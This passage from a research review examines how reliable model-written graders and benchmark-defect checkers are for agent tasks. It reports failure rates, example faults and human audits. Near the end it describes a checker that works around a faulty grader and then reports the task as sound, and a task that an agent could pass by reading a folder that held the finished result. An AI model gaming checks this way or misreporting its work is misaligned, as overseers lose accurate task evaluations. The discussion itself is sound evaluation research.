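| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
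| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model was better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. The ranking of the models is less certain, because each model wrote each grader only once and the agent program greatly affected the results. Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 26.2 in Codex.

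The kind of task mattered even more. Averaged over the models, graders accepted 79.2% of valid solutions to function-calling tasks, 40.2% for coding tasks, and 27.7% for tasks where they had to judge what happened in an environment. Many generated tool-use tasks are of the last kind.

### Graders that reject everything

Graders that fail every solution to their task, right or wrong, caused between 88% and 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed. A separate batch of graders written by GPT-6 Astra shows how much such graders affect the averages. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

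| GPT-6 Astra's graders | Number | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 222 | 64% | 95% |
| Those that reject everything | 75 | 0% | 100% |
| The rest | 147 | 97% | 92% |

Without the 75, the graders are slightly more likely to accept a bad solution than to reject a good one. So the main problem is that about a third of the graders contain a condition that none of the valid solutions meets, not that all of them are a bit too strict.

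On the tasks that involve an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted none of the attacks but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. Tests that use only bad work would make such graders look excellent, because they reject every error and every attack.

In a model that Gupta and Joshi describe, a grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is truly correct, and they multiply the training signal by exactly (A + R − 100)/100. Under that model, this batch's score of 59 would leave 59% of the signal on every task. But the errors here also depend on the task, so about a third of the tasks would give no signal and the rest would keep about 89% on average.

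### The bank-card task

One of the fatal conditions appears in a task from τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agent has to submit a customer's application for a bank card and record why the customer is closing an account. Its tools include a read-only query that looks up the customer's past disputes.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader that rejected any solution using a tool outside a permitted list, in order to catch unrelated changes to the bank's records. The list omitted the dispute query, which reads records without changing them. All nine valid solutions use this query to look up the dispute history, so the grader rejected all nine as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" before running any of them in the environment.

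GPT-6 Astra had tried its grader on a solution that it expected to pass. The test failed because the grader could not replay the solution after the model had used up its 20 runs of the environment. The model submitted the grader anyway and acknowledged that the testing was incomplete. More runs would not have revealed the missing tool, because the test solution didn't use the dispute query either.

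A grader can pass the model's own test and still reject valid solutions. In a task based on a bug in Django, a web framework, GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader that rejects changes to any file named `__init__.py`. The task doesn't forbid such changes, and all four valid solutions make them. The model's own test solution fixed the bug in `query.py`, so the grader accepted it. When a model writes both the grader and the test solution, it bases them on the same reading of the task, so a pass shows only that the grader matches that reading.

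Neither more tests of the same kind nor tests on invalid solutions would help. The Django grader rejected all ten invalid solutions, but a grader can reject an invalid solution for the wrong reason. When run in another agent program, GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader for the same task without the file rule. That grader accepted all four valid solutions and rejected all ten invalid ones.

Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 graders written by GPT-6 Astra to conditions that the task did not impose. For eight of them, the self-tests used only solutions that the faulty condition allowed. For the other eight, no correct solution passed during testing. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common each kind is.

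Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort did not solve the problem. Its score changed by +0.5 in one agent program and −1.3 in another. In the first program, the higher setting also made the model use up its 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4.

### Other evidence on strictness

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found the same tendency while building a system that helps models write graders. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, the system's graders nearly always returned a verdict but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The evidence is not fully independent because the two projects share authors.

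Part of the cause may be how the system tests draft graders. If a draft crashes or accepts a solution known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model gets one chance to repair it. The system has no correct solution to test them with at that stage, so a grader that rejects everything passes.

The system also gives the model general rules, such as making each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. On τ²-bench, removing these rules lowered agreement with the official graders from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without them, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct solutions, even though it still had the extra task information the system supplies.

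A grader can catch more bad work without rejecting more good work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning led a model to write tests that rejected 87.4% of incorrect code repairs, up from 73.0%, and also accepted more of the correct ones.

Generated graders can be very reliable in a narrow formal field. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), programs check proposed counterexamples in mathematics. One author reviewed 177 of the programs' verdicts and traced no error to a faulty program. But the test problems came from a pool in which each program had already accepted one model-written counterexample. This excluded any grader that rejects everything, which may explain much of the difference from VerifierBench.

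### Carrying out the task first

A model can avoid some of these mistakes by doing the task before it writes the grader. Opus 4.8 wrote two graders for another τ²-bench task, in which a customer exchanges a pair of earbuds, using a different agent program for each. In one program, it made the exchange and recorded the resulting database, and its grader accepted all nine valid solutions. In the other, it only wrote down the exchange it expected, and its grader accepted none of them. Both graders rejected all eight invalid solutions.

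*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* uses validation programs to do this routinely for 7,400 machine-written tasks on copies of 149 websites. One task is to find the name and minimum price of the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. Its validation program runs the search, and the result becomes the answer that the grader checks for.

Four graduate students then reviewed about 30 of the tasks. They could carry out 90% of them on the websites, but they judged only 76% of the graders correct. With so few tasks, either figure could be off by ten percentage points or more. Still, a validation program evidently doesn't guarantee a correct grader.

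The most common fault was that resetting a website refilled its database with different random data, which made the stored answer wrong. The apartment task may be an example, since the paper gives "Reed-Hill Apartments" as the expected answer in one place and "The Charles at Bexley" in another. Rerunning the validation program after a reset catches this fault.

A validation program does not catch a grader that is too loose. One task asks how many results appear after filtering a pet-adoption site to cats, and the grader requires the reply to include "2". If the grader only matches text, "12" would pass. A validation program also can't reveal a misread or ambiguous instruction, because it computes the answer from the same reading. For the question "Which region did best in March?", a program that adds up the orders would confirm North every time, even if "best" was meant differently.

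Some generated environments have a best possible score that a program can calculate. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) replays up to three strategies in such environments: the optimal one, a greedy one, and one that does nothing. The optimal strategy must reach the precomputed best score. An audit of 80 finished environments found no failures.

Running tasks seems to be a much better check of solvability than having a model read them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites with tasks and found a working sequence of actions for only 48.6% of the tasks. A single GPT-4 checker raised this to 70.4%, and a full process of checks and repairs raised it to 94.8%. The full process partly guarantees its own high figure, because it keeps repairing a website until every task has such a sequence or it runs out of attempts. But people's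 success rate on the tasks also rose, from 36.9% with no checking to 54.3% with the single checker and 91.4% with the full process. As with the recorded solutions in *SKT*, these results don't show whether the graders were right.

### Program graders and a model judge compared with people

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' verdicts with those of human annotators. Models wrote 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications, along with programs that inspect each application's files and settings. The annotators judged 120 completed attempts. The program graders reached the same verdict on 113 of them, and a model judge did so on 95.

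The difference was smaller on single requirements, where agreement was 97.3% against 92.2%. A task has about seven requirements on average and passes only if all are met, so an error rate a few percentage points higher on each requirement can change a much larger share of task verdicts.

The model judge worked from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. In one example, an agent should have typed "alpha" and "beta" into neighbouring spreadsheet cells but put both words in one cell. The result looks nearly right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the spreadsheet detects the error. A model judge that could open the files might do much better than 95.

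The program graders also benefited from earlier repairs. Their first versions agreed with people on only about 85% of the same 120 attempts, not far above the model judge's 79%. To find faults, Wei and colleagues had an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the graders' verdicts with a model judge's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the grader was at fault in 76 of these. The system repaired 68 of the 76.

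One of the faulty graders rejected correct work in darktable, a photo editor. The agent had tagged three photos as instructed, but the grader looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer stored them. The search produced an error, which the grader counted as four failed requirements. I think this is a good use for a model judge, because it can point to a likely fault even if it is no more reliable than the grader, though it will miss any mistake they both make.

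The result of 113 out of 120 applies only to tasks that suit program graders. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with requirements that a program could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes.

### Minimum tests for a generated grader

These experiments suggest that a checker should run at least three kinds of solution through every grader. The first is a complete, correct solution, which must pass. This check alone would have exposed the one-third of GPT-6 Astra's graders that rejected everything, provided the solution did not share their mistakes. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a pipeline for command-line tasks, already requires the reference solution to earn full marks. But the same model rewrites the instruction, the solution and the tests together, so all three can contain the same misreading. The bank-card grader might well have passed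 its author's own solution if enough runs had been left.

Other permitted solutions must therefore pass too. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) attributes many unfair graders to authors who base the checks on their own solution instead of the instruction. Preferably, a different model should write the alternative solutions from the instruction and the tool definitions. A program can also generate some of them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, for example, add a harmless read-only call to a reference solution and require the modified solution to pass. Doing this with every read-only tool would have exposed the flaw in the bank-card grader.

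*Good Benchmarks* also suggests testing the grader by temporarily naming the method in the instruction and seeing whether a well-guided agent can pass. If the agent still fails, the grader is a likely cause. If it passes, the grader accepts that method but may still reject others.

A grader must reject near misses, which are solutions that are almost correct. Checking only that it rejects an agent that does nothing is too easy a test. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that on 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the official grader rejected such an agent but caught only 53% of near misses on average. They made each near miss by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly. A near miss should break only one requirement, so that a rejection shows that the grader checks that requirement. Yin and colleagues recommend similar tests but have not measured how many faulty graders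 these tests would catch.

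## Tests of checkers against known defects

The most direct way to measure a checker is to give it tasks with known defects and count how many it finds. Benchmark maintainers often publish corrected versions of their tasks, so researchers don't have to plant defects themselves. They give the checker the old version and use the correction as the answer key. People wrote most of the tasks in this section, so the results mainly show how well checkers find human mistakes.

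### Comparing the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a checker that reads a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings together and looks for conflicts between them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, the instruction names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. A solver that follows the instruction therefore analyses the wrong data. In another task, the instruction asks for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader looks for names such as "Foscarnet". The conflicting parts don't look wrong separately, and several rounds of human review had missed both defects. *AgentSuite*, a platform for auditing agent benchmarks, also looks for mismatches between connected parts, with both fixed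 rules and model review.

BenchGuard puts the whole task into one prompt, which takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out what output and computation the instruction asks for.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Trace the grader, and check that it tests what the instruction asks and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for missing information, contradictions and impossible requirements in the instruction.
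5. Look for missing packages, wrong paths and resource limits in the environment.
6. Merge duplicate findings and write the report.

Phase 4 sensibly treats missing information as a defect only if the solver can't find it in the files. An instruction can therefore leave out a column's name, which the solver can see by opening the file, but not the statistical threshold the author had in mind. Phase 6 counts two findings as one if a single fix would resolve both. Each finding must include evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1, and BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence values are not calibrated probabilities.

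### Defects that experts had corrected

The best test of BenchGuard uses the 50-task version of BixBench, a set of computational-biology questions. Experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Phylo, a company that employs some of the researchers, published the revised set, but the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

A second model compared each finding with each known issue. It counted a match as exact if both described the same root cause, and as partial if the finding identified the right area but not the problem. The table shows the results for five models, with findings on the 17 revised tasks listed separately from those on the other 33.

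| Model | Issues matched exactly (of 24) | Matched exactly or partly | Findings on revised tasks | Findings on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 (54%) | 19 (79%) | 31 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 (50%) | 21 (88%) | 43 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 (46%) | 23 (96%) | 42 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (38%) | 14 (58%) | 17 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 (33%) | 14 (58%) | 30 | 28 |
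| All five pooled | 20 (83%) | 23 (96%) | 163 | 220 |

Partial matches are easy on this set because 21 of the 24 issues are instructions that leave something out. Gemini 3.0 Flash flagged such omissions 78 times in 50 tasks, so it unsurprisingly matched nearly every issue at least partially. It identified the actual problem less than half the time.

The five models made 383 findings in total, and only 51 of them (13%) exactly matched a known issue. The models averaged 1.9 findings each per task that the experts had revised and 1.3 per task they had not, so the number of findings is a weak indicator of whether a task is broken.

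Some of the unmatched findings are real defects that the experts missed. In one task, all five models reported that the reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings that did not even partly match a known issue, and considered 24 of them strong evidence of a real inconsistency. Those 24 described five distinct problems. Most of the others were complaints about the grader with no demonstrated effect on scores, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the solver already had.

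Sorting all 272 took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each. At that speed, a reviewer could dismiss a subtle defect. The audit itself cost less than $15 for all five models.

BenchGuard's recall on ScienceAgentBench is higher but is weaker evidence. Opus 4.6 recovered 83% of 12 known defects, the other four models recovered 58% each, and the five models combined recovered 92%. But the audit itself had found those 12 defects, which the benchmark's authors then confirmed. The defects are therefore real, but these recall figures don't measure the share of all defects that BenchGuard finds, because a defect that every model missed would not be among the 12. Tu and colleagues make the same point. They also refined their list of defect types while auditing both benchmarks, which may have raised recall slightly on BixBench too.

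### Why pooling raises recall and false alarms together

Rejecting a task whenever any checker in a pool objects finds more defects but also raises more false alarms, as with repeated runs of a single model. The middle columns of this table show the effect for five hypothetical checkers that each independently catch half of the flawed tasks and reject 10% of the sound ones. The last column gives the actual exact-match recall on BixBench.

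| Rule | Flawed tasks caught | Sound tasks rejected | Actual recall on BixBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model objects | 50% | 10% | 33–54% |
| Any of five objects | 97% | 41% | 83% |
| At least two of five object | 81% | 8% | 63% |
| At least three of five object | 50% | 1% | 46% |

Models tend to miss the same issues. At least one of the five models matched each of 83% of the BixBench issues, but their individual scores imply that this figure would have been about 95% if their misses had been independent. All five missed an ambiguous "frequency ratio".

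The models' unnecessary complaints seem to overlap less than the real defects they find. The two Claude models made 30 of the 36 complaints that a grader ignored random variation, while GPT-5.4 made all seven complaints about a biased model judge. If many of these complaints are false alarms, pooling the models' reports produces nearly as many false alarms as the separate reports combined, while recall rises less than it would if the models missed defects independently. Requiring two models to name the same problem should remove many false alarms, but on BixBench it would also have lost five of the 20 issues that the pool found.

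Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on what happens to a rejected task. If 30% of a pipeline's drafts are flawed, about 2% of the tasks accepted under the "any of five" rule would be flawed, compared with 19% for a single checker. A developer who can easily generate more tasks may accept losing 41% of the sound ones for that, but a maintainer with 89 tasks that each took experts hours has to read every complaint rather than discard the flagged tasks.

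A single agent that can open files may do as well as a pool of models that cannot. When Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard's method in the Codex agent program, Codex matched 83% of the BixBench issues exactly, the same as all five models together, but found only 58% of the ScienceAgentBench defects. Claude Code scored 58% on BixBench and 83% on ScienceAgentBench. Each set has so few defects that it is hard to tell which of these differences would recur.

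### Reading the task alone or with its run records

Some defects show up only when an agent attempts the task, so Auto Benchmark Audit, the checker in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), has two modes. In static mode, an agent reads the instruction, reference answer, grader and supporting files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of earlier rollouts, including the solver's actions and the grader's output.

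Both modes rate defects on the same scale, based on how five competent developers would fare if given the instruction without seeing the tests. A defect is major if the instruction leaves out something that expertise could not supply, or if the tests check the wrong thing. It is minor if a developer could fill in what is missing with some work. The checker reports no defect if a task is merely difficult.

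Auto Benchmark Audit's most convincing recall figure comes from its trajectory mode. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed fixes to 22 tasks without seeing the audit, and Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from those fixes. Running on Opus 4.6, the checker found 14 of the issues exactly (67%), or 17 (81%) if partial matches count. A partial match can mean that the checker identified the problem but never filed a finding, so 67% is the better figure when only reported findings are useful.

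Even the 67% may be a little high. One of the 21 issues, a test that downloads data from GitHub, was not among the maintainers' fixes, and without it the checker found 13 of 20, or 65%. Wang and colleagues also left out four of the 22 tasks because the changes were routine maintenance, such as adding memory to stop a run from crashing, though a solver would probably consider such a crash a defect. With only 21 issues, the true recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 83%.

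The two modes often disagree. Across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, static mode marked as major an average of 53% of the issues that trajectory mode marked as major (range 29% to 63%). Some disagreement is expected, because a change to a file during a run is visible only in the records. But two runs of the same mode would probably disagree too, as repeated runs of Opus 5 did on mechanics problems in Yang and Wang's tests.

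The overlap also gives a rough estimate of recall. If every finding were real and the two modes made independent mistakes, static mode would find 53% of all major defects. The true share would be lower because the same model does both audits and will tend to miss the same defects. False alarms from trajectory mode have the opposite effect on the estimate, since static mode has no reason to repeat them.

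Giving a checker records of agents' runs doesn't always help it find defects. When Tu and colleagues gave BenchGuard the full programs that agents had written for ScienceAgentBench tasks, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 58% to 83%, and no model got worse. On BixBench, they supplied only short summaries of the runs. Gemini 3.0 Flash's recall rose from 46% to 67%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 54% to 33%. A summary may leave out the step that exposes the defect, though results from single runs on 24 issues can also vary this much by chance.

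### Naming the right defect

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which uses defects that benchmark authors acknowledged when they updated Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The checker sees only the original tasks and gets credit only if it names the actual defect, a rule known as root-cause matching. GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent program found 35% to 60% of the defects under this rule, depending on the set of tasks. Counting every flag on a flawed task as a success would overstate detection by up to 54 percentage points.

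A checker can flag a defective task for the wrong reason, as happened in an audit of Terminal-Bench 2. For the blog post *every benchmark is broken*, Claude Opus 4.5 rated how well each task's tests covered its instruction. It marked down a task about extracting moves from a video because the tests required only 90% accuracy, but the instruction states that threshold. The task also depended on a live YouTube link, a defect that the maintainers fixed. Opus 4.5, whose prompt asked only about the tests, never mentioned the link, but a simple count of flagged tasks would credit it with finding that defect.

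If a pipeline discards flagged tasks, the checker doesn't have to give the right reason for flagging a flawed task, because the task is removed either way. But the pipeline's developers need to know how many sound tasks they are losing. Root-cause matching helps a little with this, because a checker can no longer score well by flagging everything. The reason matters in pipelines that repair tasks, such as *SKT*, because a model that misdiagnoses a task will change something that was fine and leave the defect in place.

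The model that decides whether two descriptions match introduces some error. Tu and colleagues repeated the BixBench matching with three judge models, and the pool matched 20, 19 and 17 of the 24 issues. Its 83% would therefore have been 71% with the strictest judge. The researchers checked the exact matches behind the 83% by hand and found none wrong.

A checker may also stop after finding the first defect in a task that has several. Five of the 17 revised BixBench tasks had more than one. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested this with defects planted in agents' run records instead of in tasks. When a record had two defects, the two models reported exactly one of them in 62% to 100% of cases and both in at most 33%. But the prompts stated that there was only one defect, which could explain much of the result. A checker's prompt should probably not suggest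 how many defects to expect.

Known-defect tests also need checking, because their answer keys can be wrong. In that study, the procedure for planting one defect accidentally created a second, an edit with no record of who made it. The answer key at first omitted the second defect, so auditors that reported it lost points for a false alarm.

### How a checker came to blame its own code

Task Verification Bench also gave the checker access to the test harness, the software that runs a solution and grades it, so that the checker could attempt the task and see the result. This had a drawback with GPT-5.4, which tended to conclude that its own code was wrong, rather than the benchmark, when its solution failed. Gemini tended to avoid this, and the choice of model mattered more than the design of the pipeline.

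Such a mistake could happen in the SMILES task. A checker reads the instruction, writes a list of drugs in SMILES notation, and runs the grader, which rejects the list. If the checker assumes the grader is right, it will look for a bug in its own program, eventually try drug names, and pass. It may then report the task as sound, having worked around the defect it was supposed to find.

In ordinary programming, it is reasonable to assume that a failed test means the new code is wrong, because it usually is. Models that learn to code by passing tests probably pick up this assumption for the same reason. But a checker has to consider that either the code or the test could be wrong. For example, when BenchGuard's prompt includes another agent's program, it instructs the model to treat the program as one plausible reading of the task and not to assume that it is correct.

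It may also help if the checker did not write the solution. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 58% to 83% when BenchGuard showed it another agent's programs. This is only suggestive because the two experiments used different tasks, but it agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found when they separated planning from execution. As a simple precaution, the checker could write down how it reads the instruction and which outputs it would accept before it runs the grader. Any later change to that reading would be a possible defect to report.

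### Flags on 34,285 tasks

Wang and colleagues ran static mode with Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at roughly $0.60 per task. The checker flagged major defects in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share flagged with major defects was 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks, and over 41% for medicine and safety. Many of the benchmarks are sets of questions with no environment, so the overall 25.7% is not a defect rate for agent tasks.

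Most of these tasks have no answer key, so their quality depends on how often the checker's flags are right. Wang and colleagues had people review a sample of findings from 12 widely used benchmarks. The reviewers fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. When the checker ran in trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, they fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings. The reviewers judged arguments the checker had already made. This is easier than finding defects from scratch, but it also makes reviewers easier to persuade.

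A false alarm can look convincing. One task instructs agents to find sources on 20 AI models, preferably official websites. According to the checker, the grader accepts only a link to one user's personal copy of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 code, so an agent that follows the instructions must fail. The finding cited exact lines in the grader and the reference file, but the human reviewer disagreed with it.

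A rough correction for false flags and missed defects changes the 25.7% flag rate little. If 73% of flagged tasks had a major defect, the true positives would be about 19% of all tasks. If the checker finds about two thirds of such defects, as it did on Terminal-Bench 2, the real share would be about 28%. The two rates come from different modes and from a few benchmarks, so the calculation mainly shows that a flag rate can be roughly right even when many individual flags are wrong. A roughly correct overall rate is of little use to a pipeline that has to decide about each task.

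Wang and colleagues also recalculated public scores after removing every task that trajectory mode had flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. This is consistent with the flagged tasks being unfair, but removing the hardest sound tasks would also raise scores. The checker had read records showing which solvers failed, so it may have flagged tasks because solvers had failed them, although it also flagged a fair number that the agents had passed. The human reviews are better evidence that the flags were right.

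Some rankings changed too. On Terminal-Bench 2, one agent rose seven places to fourth, and another fell seven places to twelfth. One entry on SWE-bench Verified rose eight places, but the entries originally ranked fourth to fifteenth had been within three points of each other. Repairing tasks seems to change rankings less than removing tasks does. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that fixing 28 of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the order of 19 agents.

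A checker can also test its own findings, which reduces false alarms without an answer key. Zhang and colleagues, whose Veritas system helps models write graders, did this for 82 tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. One agent reported suspected faults in the graders. A second agent saw only the finding and the source code, and tried to refute it. If the finding survived and could be turned into a concrete solution, the system ran that solution through the real grader. These runs confirmed that the graders of 27 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Such a run is stronger evidence than a reviewer's agreement, because anyone can repeat it and check the result. But someone still has to decide whether the solution is correct, which is hard when the instruction is ambiguous. The method also misses faults that the first agent didn't suspect.

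### What known-defect sets leave out

An answer key contains only the defects that somebody found and fixed. If people and models find the same kinds of defects easy to spot, a checker's recall on the key will be higher than its recall on all defects. The dropped BixBench samples show that models sometimes detect defects that experts miss, but these detections don't raise measured recall because the defects aren't in the key. Some entries in the key are also doubtful. For example, one expert revision added an instruction to report a result as a decimal, although the grader already accepted both decimals and percentages.

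Loose graders, which accept wrong work, are probably underrepresented among known defects. Maintainers hear about tasks that reject good work because people complain when solvers fail, but nobody complains about undeserved points. Among the 21 Terminal-Bench 2 issues, only one was clearly a way to pass without doing the work. In that task, `fix-git`, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website, but files with the finished result were in a folder the agent could read. Auto Benchmark Audit missed this flaw, while Opus 4.5 found it in the audit for *every benchmark is broken* and gave the task the lowest rating of any, which is a good argument for using more than one checker. Zhang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in the graders for Agents' Last Exam and found that accepting wrong work was more common than rejecting correct work.

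The keys also over-represent defects that a model can find by reading. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* concludes that models can reduce the work of finding faults in a task's text, but that infrastructure faults still need human experts. BixBench's key contains no infrastructure faults, which can occur in many more places in a generated task with a simulated website or a dozen connected tools.

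These tests also include no tasks known to be sound, so they can't give a proper false-alarm rate. The 33 BixBench tasks that the experts left unchanged come closest, but at least one of them has the dropped samples. Newer models may well do better. But corrected versions of the benchmarks are now public, and a model trained on them could recall a known defect without being able to find a new one.

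Machine-written tasks raise a further difficulty, because a model has usually checked them already. Suppose that models can detect only half of all defects, and find each of those 80% of the time. A first check then finds 40 of every 100 defects. Of the 60 that remain, models can detect only 10, so a second check of the same kind would find 8, or 13%.

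## Human review of machine-written and tool-use tasks

Developers can estimate how many flawed tasks get past an automated checker by having people review a sample of the tasks it accepted. In published reviews of tool-use tasks, the share with problems ranged from 1% to about half, but the reviews measured different things. Some reviewers read the tasks, others judged what agents did on them, and one researcher wrote a program to compare requests with stored answers.

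### Reviewers who judged the tasks

The best results come from tasks that language models wrote. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 263 pairs of tasks that test whether agents stop when they should. One task in each pair is a sound request, and the other has a small change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The altered version leaves out the booking code, and the inbox contains several boarding-pass emails.

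GPT-5.4 wrote the pairs, starting from requests in eight existing benchmarks, and also wrote the 42 simulated environments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each stage and looked for reasons an agent could reasonably carry out the altered request. Finally, a program replayed the planned tool calls for the sound request and rejected the pair if those calls failed.

Three authors then reviewed 100 pairs, drawn about equally from eight types of change. They approved a pair if an agent could complete the sound request with the tools provided, the altered version gave a real reason to stop, and the system prompt did not hint at what to do. Individually, they approved 96%, 94% and 98% of the pairs, and all three gave the same verdict on 89%. The paper also reports that at least two of them agreed on every pair, which is guaranteed with three reviewers and two possible verdicts.

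The authors rarely flagged the same pairs. Their approval rates imply 12 "flawed" votes, which fell on 11 different pairs, so only one pair got two votes and none got three. If each author had flagged the same number of pairs at random, about 0.4 pairs would have received two or more votes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect, was only 0.045. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of kappa when nearly all verdicts are the same, and prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.921. But AC1 is high mostly because the authors agreed about sound pairs, and the low kappa correctly shows that they agreed little about flawed ones.

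Three people from outside the project later reviewed 40 other pairs and agreed much more closely with each other. They approved 92.5%, 95.0% and 92.5% of the pairs, and disagreed about only one. Their kappa was 0.866, although they too approved nearly all the pairs.

By majority vote, the outside reviewers found 3 of 40 pairs flawed (7.5%), and the authors found 1 of 100 (1%). Authors may be more lenient towards their own tasks, but even if the true rates were equal, at least three of the four flawed pairs would fall among the outsiders' 40 about 7% of the time. If a single vote is enough to count a pair as flawed, the comparison reverses, with the authors flagging 11% and the outsiders 7.5%.

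None of these figures measures how well the automated checks worked. Before the final count, Liu and colleagues held three rounds of review, with 100 pairs in each, and fixed the pipeline after every round. They found ambiguous requests, environments that failed to load properly, and system prompts that gave away the expected behavior. The share of flawed pairs in the first round would have been closest to a false approval rate for the automated checks, but they do not report it.

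Like *AM-Bench*, the pairs could also be used to test checkers. In 135 of them, the altered version lacks a necessary detail, is ambiguous, contradicts itself or needs a tool that the agent does not have, and a checker should catch each of these flaws.

### Reviewers who judged what agents did

Some flaws are easier to see once an agent has attempted the task. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the software company SAP that uses language models to write tasks in which the user asks for something against the rules. The pipeline extracts rules from an agent's policy document, finds suitable records in a database, and writes a request with a list of assertions, plain-language statements of what the agent must do. It accepts a task only after checking that the task's facts match the database and that the correct response is possible. GPT-4.1 then judges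 whether an agent's run satisfies the assertions.

The researchers had people check a random sample of runs on these tasks, which use the airline setting of τ²-bench and the phone-assistant setting of ToolSandbox, another benchmark. The paper does not identify the reviewers.

| Reviewers' verdict | Airline | ToolSandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Runs marked fully successful** | **10** | **10** |
| Correct | 6 | 4 |
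| Wrong or loose assertion | 2 | 2 |
| Judge error | 1 | 2 |
| Request lacks necessary details | 1 | 2 |
| **Runs marked unsuccessful** | **15** | **12** |
| Agent's fault | 10 | 9 |
| Invalid task | 4 | 2 |
| Invalid data | 1 | 0 |
| Judge error | 0 | 1 |

Human review confirmed only half of the 20 "successful" runs. For ToolSandbox alone, the result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. The samples may be even less informative, because the main experiments used only 15 tasks per benchmark with eight runs each, so several sampled runs may come from the same task.

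One published airline task shows how loose the assertions can be. The user wants to book a trip from Savannah to Turin, update the passenger's details and check the flight's status. The task should test whether the agent states the booking reference and lists the baggage allowances and fees. But its two assertions check only which airports the agent chooses and which connecting flight it books. An agent could leave out the booking reference and baggage information, skip the passenger update and status check, and still get full marks.

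Other faults are in the request. In two of the successful ToolSandbox runs, the request left out required parameters, so the reviewers could not tell whether the agent had acted correctly. Two of the invalid airline tasks had contradictory dates. One published ToolSandbox task begins "You are which was updated at 2026-05-13 17:56:15", apparently because a timestamp ended up where the user's name should be. A check against the database would not catch this error if the timestamp is genuine.

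Reviewing both successful and failed runs was a good choice because they expose different flaws. A loose assertion passes runs that should fail, so a review of failed runs alone would have missed it. Impossible tasks mostly appear among the failures. Task or data faults explain 7 of the 20 successes and 7 of the 27 failures, but neither figure is the share of flawed tasks.

The loose assertions also affect training, because the pipeline keeps only runs scored as fully successful as examples for other models. If the sample is typical, many of those examples show an agent doing the wrong thing or only part of the task. Training on them still raised average scores in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, though each benchmark had only 10 to 15 test tasks.

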